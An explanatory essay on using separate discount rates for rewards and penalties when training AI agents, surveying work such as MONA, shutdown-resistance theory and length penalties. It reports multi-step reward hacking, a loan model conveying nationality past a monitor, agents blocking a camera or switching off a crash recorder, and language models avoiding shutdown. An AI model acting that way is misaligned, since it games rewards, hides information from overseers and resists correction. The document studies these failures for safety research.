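Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tested separate discount factors for a reward and a penalty. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths problems, rewarding correct answers and deducting 0.05 points for each token in a repeated passage. They expected a lower discount factor to work better for the penalty because it would concentrate the penalty on the repeated tokens.

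The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four sets of test questions. The first row is the model before reinforcement learning.

| γ_r (correctness) | γ_c (repetition) | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 1 | 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |
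| 0.999 | 0.999 | 53.5 | 2.1 | 19.5 | 30.7 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 55.2 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 32.0 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 47.9 | 0.2 | 15.6 | 25.5 |

On three of the four tests, the best setting discounted the penalty slightly and left the reward undiscounted. But it beat no discounting by at most 2.3 points, while discounting the reward lowered scores by much more. With a discount factor of 0.99 for both, the model ended up worse than it started on every test. It also switched approaches more often, apparently abandoning any that did not quickly lead to an answer. Yeo and colleagues suggest that the useful early steps were getting too little credit.

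A lower γ_c also makes the total penalty smaller. If a model repeats itself for 1,000 tokens, the total penalty counted against the first of those tokens is 50 points with γ_c = 1, about 32 with 0.999 and 5 with 0.99. The reward for a correct answer is at most 2. Yeo and colleagues kept the penalty at 0.05 per token, so some of the benefit of a lower γ_c may have come from a milder penalty. Separating the two effects would require retuning the penalty weight for each γ_c, which the robot experiments did not do either.

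The experiment didn't include any setting with γ_c above γ_r, the usual human pattern. But Yeo and colleagues found that a higher discount factor worked better for another penalty, the 10 points the model lost if it ran out of space. This makes sense because thousands of tokens contribute to an overlong answer, while repetition starts at an identifiable place. The best discount factor seems to depend on the distance between a mistake and its penalty rather than on whether the reward is positive or negative.

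The penalty was for wasted text, not harm. The paper used two discount rates to help the model learn, and it does not imply that late repetition matters less than early repetition.

### Rewards that shrink with length

Discounting can also make models finish sooner. Ayoub and colleagues multiplied the reward for a correct answer by γ once for every token of reasoning, but did not discount the reward for correct formatting:

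R = γ^K · r_correct + r_format

K is the number of reasoning tokens. Every token in the answer gets the same total, so early tokens do not get less credit than late ones, as they would under ordinary discounting. The discount only makes a long correct answer worth less than a short one.

Ayoub and colleagues prove that if γ is close enough to 1 and the set of possible policies is finite, the best policy maximises accuracy first and minimises length second. For example, with γ = 0.9999, cutting a correct answer from 217 tokens to 170 raises its value by about half a percent. Training would favour that cut if accuracy stayed the same, but not if the model lost one percent of its correct answers.

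On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the discount shortened one model's responses by 22% and another's by 13%, with practically the same accuracy. When the researchers discounted the whole response instead of only the reasoning, accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The models sometimes left out the formatting that the checking program needed, or shortened the final answer by dropping zeros from long numbers. According to Ayoub and colleagues, popular training software that allows discounting applies it to both rewards.

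The same idea appears in training over several turns, where a turn is one attempt or one use of a tool. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) lets a model keep answering until it is right. The reward for a correct answer shrinks with each turn, and the designers subtract a separate penalty for repeating earlier answers. That penalty depends on how many of the answers were different and is not discounted.

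*Kevin* (2025) instead uses discounting to give each turn some credit for the improvements it leads to. Its model rewrites a program for a graphics chip over several turns, and a good version is sometimes followed by a broken one. Scoring only the last version would ignore the good one. Each turn's reward is therefore either the discounted sum of the scores from that turn on or the highest of those discounted scores.

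Designers can also control length without a discount factor. *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL* describes training that alternates between phases with and without a limit on output. This alternation cut length by 25–30% with very little loss of performance.

### Why penalties for failure usually do not shrink

If a wrong answer scored −1 and the discount factor γ were 0.999 per token, the discounted penalty would be 0.90 after 100 tokens and 0.37 after 1,000. A model likely to fail could therefore improve its discounted score by writing more. A wrong answer that scores 0 gives no such incentive, because discounting leaves 0 unchanged.

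Yeo and colleagues deliberately built this incentive into their reward. A correct answer earned 2 points if it was very short and close to 1 if it nearly reached the length limit. A wrong answer lost 10 points if it was very short and almost nothing near the limit. They wanted the model to think longer about problems it was likely to get wrong. With enough training, the model instead lengthened its answers to hard questions by repeating itself, so they needed the repetition penalty. The reward used a curve based on length, not a discount factor, but a penalty that shrinks with delay gives the same incentive.

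Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) avoids this problem. Kimi-Researcher is an agent that answers difficult questions by searching the web, in 23 steps on average. If a run of T steps ends with a correct answer worth r, step i receives

r × γ^(T−i)

so the last step gets the full reward and earlier steps get less. Moonshot applies this decay only to correct runs. Its stated aim is efficiency, since the first steps of a short successful run earn more than the first steps of a long one. An agent on a failing run gains nothing from this decay by dragging the run out.

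A summary on the Kimi website says that Kimi-Researcher also loses points for invalid tool calls and for exceeding the limits on steps or text. Since Moonshot describes the decay only for correct runs, these penalties presumably reach every step in full. In effect, γ_r is below 1 and γ_c is 1.

### What early actions learn

Moonshot doesn't give its value of γ, so suppose it is 0.98 per turn. In a run of 23 turns, the first action still gets 64% of the bonus, but an action 100 turns before the end of a longer run gets only 13%. If the penalty does not decay, that action gets all of it, so to be worth encouraging it has to raise the chance of success about 7.5 times as much as the same action on the last turn.

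Suppose an agent is repairing a large program. Running an unfamiliar command raises its chance of success by 30 percentage points and its chance of breaking a rule by 10. Success earns 1 and breaking a rule costs 1, so by the designer's own weights the command is worth running, whenever the agent does it. Training gives a different result:

| Turns before the end | Share of the bonus | Average effect of the command on the score |
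|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| 75 | 0.22 | −0.03 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 25 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Training discourages the command when more than 54 turns remain and encourages it after that. The penalty mainly shapes early actions, and the bonus increasingly shapes later ones. The agent may therefore be too timid at the start of a long task, when exploring would be most useful.

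The decay can also hide a mistake in the penalty weight. If breaking the rule is much worse than the designer's weights imply, the agent still looks careful for the first half of a long run, so a tester who watched only the first fifty turns would miss the problem.

This is the same reversal as the drone's when γ_c is above γ_r, but here it comes from how training assigns credit. Many training programs also rescale the total score, but this changes the bonus and the penalty by the same proportion, so the imbalance remains. The effect may be weaker because the agent usually doesn't know how many turns are left. The same model also produces both early and late actions, so the lessons from different stages will partly mix.

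If the designer only wants shorter runs, a small fixed penalty per turn would be enough, and it wouldn't change how success is weighted against safety. Ayoub and colleagues note that a small penalty per step has the same effect as discounting when the only reward is for a correct final answer. But unlike their discount, a fixed penalty also applies to failed runs, so it could encourage an agent to give up early.

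### Discounting for uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses "discounting" to mean reducing the weight of a reward when several value estimates disagree about an action or when human ratings of it vary. The paper distinguishes this from adjusting a discount factor, because the reduction depends on how reliable the reward seems, not on when it arrives.

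Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer cases of reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well but isn't what the designer wanted. The tests used grid worlds and simulated robots, with simulated human ratings. The method concerns the size of rewards, so its results are not evidence for or against using two discount rates.

### Harm after the episode ends

An *episode* is one run of the agent during training, from its first action to its last. Suppose an agent deletes some old backups to free up disk space, finishes its task on turn 40, and someone needs the backups a week later. The sum of penalties stops at turn 40, so the agent gets no penalty for the loss, even if penalties aren't discounted (γ_c = 1).

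A harm after the cut-off has zero weight, so no value of the penalty weight λ can make it count. Steep discounting leaves a late harm with some weight, so a designer could make it count by raising λ, though immediate harms would then count for too much.

Longer episodes help only with harms that appear soon enough to include. For later harms, the score has to include a prediction made before the episode ends. A reviewer could inspect the agent's work on turn 40, notice the missing backups and subtract points for the likely harm. A safety critic trained on longer runs could supply a similar estimate. The quality of the prediction then matters more than γ_c.

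### MONA: a short horizon with a far-sighted overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose *MONA* (*myopic optimization with non-myopic approval*), which trains an agent only on the reward for its present step. This deliberately limits the agent's horizon to one step, which is the same as setting γ to 0. The reward for each step includes an *approval* score, in which an overseer predicts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer.

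MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, where an early action sets up a later one that earns an undeserved reward. Ordinary training credits the early action with the later reward, which gives the agent an incentive to learn it. MONA removes that incentive, even when nobody would notice the hack, because it doesn't credit the early action with the later reward.

A moderately low discount factor would not give the same protection. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that is twenty steps away is still worth 12 now, so a large enough reward can make a long scheme worthwhile. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a version that counts only the next few steps, so rewards within that limit can keep their full value.

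Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned a small reward for correct tests and a larger one if the program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs scored well on its own tests and badly on a separate, thorough set. The MONA model had a lower measured score but did better on the thorough tests. The researchers ran each method ten times and used the same rewards for both, so the difference came from the horizon.

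In the second setting, a model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers had made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor could impose a penalty of up to 1 point for references to nationality.

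Both models learned to avoid the penalty almost completely, with average penalties below 0.002. But the ordinary model still conveyed the applicant's nationality indirectly, by describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, than for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary model's score fell sharply and the MONA model's did not.

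The monitor could not detect the ordinary model's violation, so there was no penalty for the model to discount too steeply. The penalty may have had little effect anyway. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, and the model still hid the information, probably because it tended not to mention nationality even before training.

The third setting was a grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box, as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all,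 but at some horizons it still performed well without blocking the camera.

### What approval can and cannot replace

Approval can account for harm that occurs after the episode ends, because the overseer judges an action by its expected consequences. In the backup example, the overseer would give the deletion a low rating as soon as the agent did it, so the agent would not need any horizon of its own.

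MONA does not settle whether harms and benefits should have different discount rates, because the overseer still has to weigh them. An overseer who reapplied two fixed rates at every step could, like the drone at the square, disapprove of a shortcut from ten steps away and approve of it from one step away. MONA would then train the agent to follow the overseer's reversals. The overseer can avoid these reversals by using a single rate for both harms and benefits.

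The overseer also has to predict outcomes without watching them. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing approval on what a fixed copy of the model decided after reading each summary. The agent learned to influence the copy through the summary's tone, and the hacking returned. MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as approval depends more on actual results.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. And it rules out good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers compare these to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players first took for a blunder and recognised as brilliant only after the game. In January 2025 the researchers thought this drawback outweighed the benefit for the systems of the time, and recommended better monitoring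 first.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined the third setting further. In the data Farquhar and colleagues released for a neural-network agent, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA and perfect approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Perfect approval is rarely available, so Heath replaced it with predictions from two trained models. One estimated the chance that an action was part of the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the chance that it was part of the trick. The approval score was the difference between the two. In the best run with calibrated predictions, the agent never hacked but did what was intended only 11.9% of the time.

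That run had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and its main problem was that the agent had not learned the task. An agent that rarely completes a task has few chances to cheat at it, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. A longer run would show whether the agent first learns to deliver one box or to block the camera.

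## Predicting and correcting an agent with two horizons

One argument against separate discount factors is that they make it harder to predict what a trained agent will do and to correct it when it does the wrong thing. This is partly true, because testers need more tests and a system that learns from human choices can misread those choices.

### Why one test is not enough

Compare two drones. The first has λ = 1 and doesn't discount penalties at all (γ_c = 1). The second has λ = 35.4 and γ_c = 0.7. A tester offers each drone an immediate reward for an action that will cause one unit of penalty d steps later, and raises the reward until the drone accepts. A drone that follows its objective exactly will accept at a price of λγ_c^d:

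| Steps until the penalty | First drone's price | Second drone's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24.8 |
| 5 | 1 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.03 |

The two drones behave identically when a harm is ten steps away, so a tester who staged harms only at that distance would give them the same rating. When the harm is one step away, the second drone looks about 25 times more careful than the first, and at 20 steps it is about 35 times more careless.

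Tests at two delays can tell them apart. The logarithm of the price at delay d is ln λ + d ln γ_c, a straight line in d. Its slope gives γ_c, and its value at zero delay gives λ. For the second drone, the price falls from 24.8 at a delay of one step to 1.0 at ten steps. That is a factor of 0.7 per step, so γ_c is 0.7 and λ is 24.8/0.7, or 35.4.

The two delays should be far apart. If each measurement could be wrong by 10%, tests at 9 and 10 steps would put the second drone's γ_c between 0.57 and 0.86 and its λ between 5 and about 240. Tests at 1 and 20 steps would narrow γ_c to between 0.69 and 0.71 and λ to between 32 and 39.

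These tests don't measure γ_r because the reward is immediate. If the reward and the penalty arrive together after d steps, the agent breaks even when the reward per unit of penalty is λ(γ_c/γ_r)^d, so the tester can learn only the ratio of the two factors. To find γ_r, the tester can offer a choice between a reward now and a larger one later.

A drone that discounted everything at 1 would produce the same table as one that discounted everything at 0.7, so the confusion can arise even when each drone discounts rewards and penalties equally. But if rewards and penalties share a discount factor, the tester can measure it with harmless choices between rewards, then use it to predict how the drone will treat late harms. With separate factors, the tester has to stage late harms to see how the drone treats them, which is easy in a simulator but difficult almost everywhere else.

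### What tests leave open

Watching an agent at work reveals much less than testing it. Abbring and Daljord (2018), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, discuss the same problem in records of people's and firms' choices. Without further assumptions, such records are compatible with any discount factor, because some set of payoffs can explain the choices under each one. Researchers therefore often assume a plausible value, such as 0.95. Abbring and Daljord show that a change that affects future payoffs but not present ones helps identify the discount factor, though it may still leave several possible values, usually a finite number. A log of a drone's flights has the same weakness, and a test that moves only the date of the harm serves the same purpose as the change they describe.

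Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, study people who have an ordinary discount factor and mark down everything that isn't immediate by a second factor. The data give a precise estimate of the product of the two factors but a poor estimate of each, because the two have nearly interchangeable effects. λ and γ_c are just as hard to separate when all the tests use similar delays. Abbring and colleagues suggest looking for preference reversals instead. For a drone, this would mean offering the same shortcut from different distances and noting where its choice changes. They also suggest checking whether people will restrict their own future choices, which would show that those people foresee a reversal.

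Tests at two delays can't determine the shape of the discount curve. Weights of 0.90 at one step and 0.35 at ten steps fit a drone that discounts exponentially with λ = 1 and γ_c = 0.9. They also fit a hyperbola with k = 0.21 and a starting weight of 1.09. At 50 steps, the exponential gives a weight of 0.005 and the hyperbola gives 0.09, about 18 times as much. A trained agent may follow neither curve, so the tester should also test the longest delays that matter.

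An agent's trade-offs also don't show *why* it gives less weight to a late harm. A drone that expects a 30% chance at each step that someone will remove the hazard makes the same trade-offs as one with γ_c = 0.7. A drone whose critic fails to predict distant crashes can show a similar pattern. The first drone needs better information, the second needs a higher γ_c, and the third needs a better critic. Showing the drone that nobody will remove the hazard should change its trade-offs only in the first case.

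A resolute agent is even harder to test, because the relative weight of its penalties changes as it runs. A tester who restarts it before every test always sees the starting weight, so some tests have to come late in a long run.

### Learning values from people who use two rates

Designers can also have a system infer a reward from human behaviour, a method called *inverse reinforcement learning*. The system has to assume something about how people discount, and a wrong assumption can badly distort the reward it infers.

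In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies the same way. They prove that for the standard models of human choice, any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5, at which point the two rewards are nearly unrelated.

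This happens because very different rewards can explain the same behaviour. Suppose a reward function gives a bonus of 990 for entering a room and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it one step later. With γ = 0.99, the penalty is worth 990 on entry, so the visit is worth nothing. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 can't infer from behaviour whether the person's reward includes this bonus and penalty. With γ = 0.98, the penalty is worth 980 on entry, so the visit is worth 10. If the bonus were 99,000 and the penalty 100,000, the visit would be worth 1,000 at γ = 0.98, and both can be scaled up without limit.

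This is a worst case. A learner that considers only simple rewards would never propose such payments, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of the problem. The designer must then be sure that the true reward is still among those the learner considers.

Knowing exactly how people discount isn't always enough to find the right policy either. In the paper with the gym example, Skalse and Abate consider a learner that knows the person's discount curve and has unlimited data. If an agent will use the learned reward with a different curve, the data can still leave too many possible rewards to identify the right policy. This holds in nearly every environment if the two curves differ at the first step. So watching a person who discounts hyperbolically may not be enough to plan well for them with a constant γ.

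Both papers assume that each person has one discount curve for everything, so the sign effect adds another error. Take someone who discounts at the average rates in Mansell and colleagues' experiment, with monthly factors of 0.905 for gains and 0.969 for losses, and who minds an immediate loss exactly as much as they like an equal gain. They would accept $91 today in return for losing $100 in three months. A learner that uses 0.905 for both predicts that they would accept $74, and can explain the difference only by inferring that losses weigh 1.2 times as much as gains. If the loss is a year away, the inferred ratio is 2.3. The learner therefore attributes loss aversion to a person who has none, and the amount grows with the delay.

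An agent that took λ = 2.3 from those answers would be too cautious about immediate harm. If the learner saw only immediate choices, it would get λ right, but the agent would then count a $100 loss a year away as $30, whereas the person counts it as $69.

Choices between two losses would expose the mistake. The same person would pay up to $91 now to avoid losing $100 in three months. No value of λ can reconcile this with a discount factor of 0.905, because λ multiplies both losses.

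In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern among experts who share a goal but differ in patience, such as doctors who take patients off ventilators sooner or later. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factors, either no reward explains the experts' behaviour, or exactly one does (apart from an added constant) and it may be wrong. In their tests with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors allowed any reward to fit, so the learner could often recover both the factors and the reward. Varied data therefore makes a wrong assumption easier to notice.

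A system that learns from people should probably allow for separate discount rates for gains and losses, but the agent shouldn't necessarily use both when it acts. If people discount losses less because they dread them, the designer needs two rates to interpret their choices but may still want the agent to use one rate when acting on their behalf.

### When one rate is good enough

For some purposes, an inaccurate model of a person works well. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI system that helps people reach a distant goal, such as a health app that reminds someone why they are doing physical therapy when they are tempted to watch television. The simulated people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt), while the AI system models them as discounting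 by the same factor at every step.

Moore and colleagues prove that with γ = 1/(1 + k), the app never skips a reminder that the person needs. A hyperbolic discount curve falls by the largest proportion on its first step, to 1/(1 + k) of its starting value. Using that factor at every step therefore never makes people look more patient than they are. With an older approximation, γ = exp(−k), the app also never skips a needed reminder, but it sends more unnecessary ones.

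For k = 1, the two discount factors are 0.5 and 0.37. Suppose a distraction worth 0.2 is available now and a goal worth 1 is two steps further away. The person values the goal at 1/3, so they pursue it. With γ = 0.5, the app predicts that they value it at 0.25 and correctly sends no reminder. With γ = 0.37, it predicts 0.14 and sends an unnecessary reminder.

The proof assumes predictable movements, no effort along the way, and reminders that work perfectly. Moore and colleagues relaxed these assumptions in simulations of 1,000 small random worlds, in which the app also had to learn where each action leads. A model with the constant factor 1/(1 + k) did better than a hyperbolic model, even one that used the person's true k. The hyperbolic model predicted people's values more accurately but missed more of the reminders they needed. When the hyperbolic model already knew where actions lead,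 it did about as well as possible.

So one constant rate can be good enough when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other and the designer picks a rate that errs toward the milder one. The simulations did not include people who reverse their plans or who discount losses and gains at different rates. Moore and colleagues also leave open whether a constant rate would work for inferring values.

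Which direction of error is harmless also depends on how the rate is used. With k = 1, a person gives a harm ten steps away a weight of 0.09, while γ = 0.5 gives it 0.001. In the app, this error leads at worst to an extra reminder. But an agent that used 0.5 as its own γ_c would give that harm 1/93 of the weight the person does.

### Preventing harm and avoiding penalties

According to the argument about incentives, an agent that looks far ahead for penalties has more reason to prevent harm, but also more reason to avoid getting caught. A short penalty horizon weakens both incentives.

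Suppose a worn rotor will cause an accident, and the drone will receive a penalty of 10 for it only if a crash recorder is running. The drone can have the rotor repaired now, which reduces its reward by 3, or switch off the recorder, which reduces it by 2. The table shows how far ahead the accident can be for each action to be worth the lost reward.

| γ_c | Repair the rotor | Switch off the recorder |
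|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 steps | 4 steps |
| 0.99 | 119 steps | 160 steps |

With the longer horizon the drone acts much earlier, but with either horizon it switches off the recorder, because that lowers its score less than repairing the rotor would. If the designer adds an immediate penalty of 5 for touching the recorder, the drone repairs the rotor instead. In this example γ_c determines when the drone acts, but what it does depends on which events the designer penalises. Shortening the horizon would be a poor fix, since the drone would still tamper with the recorder just before the accident and would no longer arrange repairs in time.

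The argument assumes that the agent plans ahead to reduce its penalties, that the penalties depend on detection rather than harm, and that interfering with detection is easier than preventing the harm. The first assumption is uncertain for trained systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that Alexander Turner, who led much of the mathematical work on power-seeking, has argued that trained policies don't optimise reward. The paper also says it is an open question whether the most advanced systems represent shutdown as a cost.

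*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supports a link between horizons and power. It defines a state's power as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible rewards and rescaled for the discount factor. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and remain there, has a power of 2/3, the average value of the higher of two such numbers. The paper proves that in many environments where someone can shut the agent down, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

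With γ = 0, this tendency can vanish, because the agent compares only the next states and ignores the options beyond them. But a short horizon does not always make an agent harmless. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) suggests that short-sighted policies might gather power that is useful soon, while far-sighted policies might gather power that is useful later.

These results use one discount factor. With two, an agent can choose the opposite of what its designer would want. Suppose an agent receives a fixed reward and a fixed penalty at every step while it runs, with λ = 1, and shutdown is worth 0. It must choose now between running forever and shutting down.

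| Reward per step | Penalty per step | γ_r | γ_c | Value of running for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 80 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.99 | −10 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −80 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 10 |

In the second row, the agent does more good than harm at every step and still prefers shutdown, while in the last row it does more harm than good at every step and prefers to keep running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that shows why these preferences matter. Under six assumptions, an agent that prefers to keep running will try to prevent people from pressing its shutdown button, and one that prefers shutdown will try to press it.

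One of the six assumptions is that interfering with the button carries no penalty in itself. Adding a penalty removes that assumption, but its timing matters. In the last row, an immediate penalty slightly above 10 would deter the agent. If a reviewer discovers the interference 20 steps later, the penalty has to exceed 82, because γ_c = 0.9 discounts it to 12% of its size. A short penalty horizon combined with a long reward horizon therefore gives an agent a reason to resist shutdown and weakens delayed penalties for doing so.

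Thorstad argues more generally that the argument that agents will resist shutdown needs claims about everything an agent values, and how much. Staying on may serve one goal but conflict with another, such as respecting what people want. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a version of the idea that power is useful for many goals, but acknowledges that the idea often doesn't help predict behaviour, because many options can't be ranked by power. It suggests that the idea will predict behaviour better where an agent could gain near-absolute power.

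Tests of language models have not isolated the effect of horizons. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that they would be shut down if they asked for the next one. Three of the thirteen models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Since the instruction made such a difference, the original figures may partly reflect confusion about which order to follow, and they are not evidence about any discount factor.

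A designer can also use MONA instead of relying on a high γ_c. MONA gives the agent a reason to prevent distant harm without also giving it a reason to tamper with a monitor many steps later.

### Separate estimates as instruments

Keeping safety separate also arguably makes an agent *easier* to correct. If one critic estimates future reward and another estimates future penalties, a designer can compare the penalty estimate for a particular situation with what happens, and adjust λ without changing the task reward.

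This works best while the policy stays fixed. Suppose a drone's critics estimate 12 units of reward and 3 of penalty for a shortcut, and 10 and 1 for the long way round. With λ = 0.5, the shortcut wins by 10.5 to 9.5. The designer can calculate that it will lose by 6 to 8 if λ rises to 2. But those estimates are based on how the drone behaves now. If a higher λ also makes it fly more carefully after the shortcut, the shortcut's figures might change to 11.5 and 1, and it would win again by 9.5 to 8. After any large change to λ, both critics have to learn again, and the designer should expect to retune the task somewhat.

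Separate critics can use the same discount factor, which makes their estimates easier to combine. Pitis points out that earlier work on merging value estimates from different tasks had assumed equal discounting without justifying it, and his theorem provides the justification.

γ_c is a poor control for adjusting caution, because changing it affects late penalties far more than early ones. A veto is easier to adjust. The designer can lower the threshold on the safety critic's estimate without changing the reward, although the task policy may need more training to work around the new limits. Either way, the critic can warn only about harms that its training data recorded, and the designer has to keep it running after training. Systems trained on a single score for a whole answer may have no such critic.

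A discounted safety estimate is also hard to read, because it mixes probability with delay. With a discount factor of 0.7, an estimate of 0.17 could mean a certain crash in five steps or a 24% chance of one at the next step. Training a second safety critic with a longer horizon can tell these apart:

| Situation | Estimate with 0.7 | Estimate with 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain crash in 5 steps | 0.17 | 0.95 |
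| 24% chance of a crash at the next step, none later | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The designer can use several horizons in this way only for monitoring and still train the agent on an objective with one discount factor. The extra critics use computing time and need enough recorded accidents to learn from, but they give the agent no reason to reverse its plans as long as they stay out of the objective.
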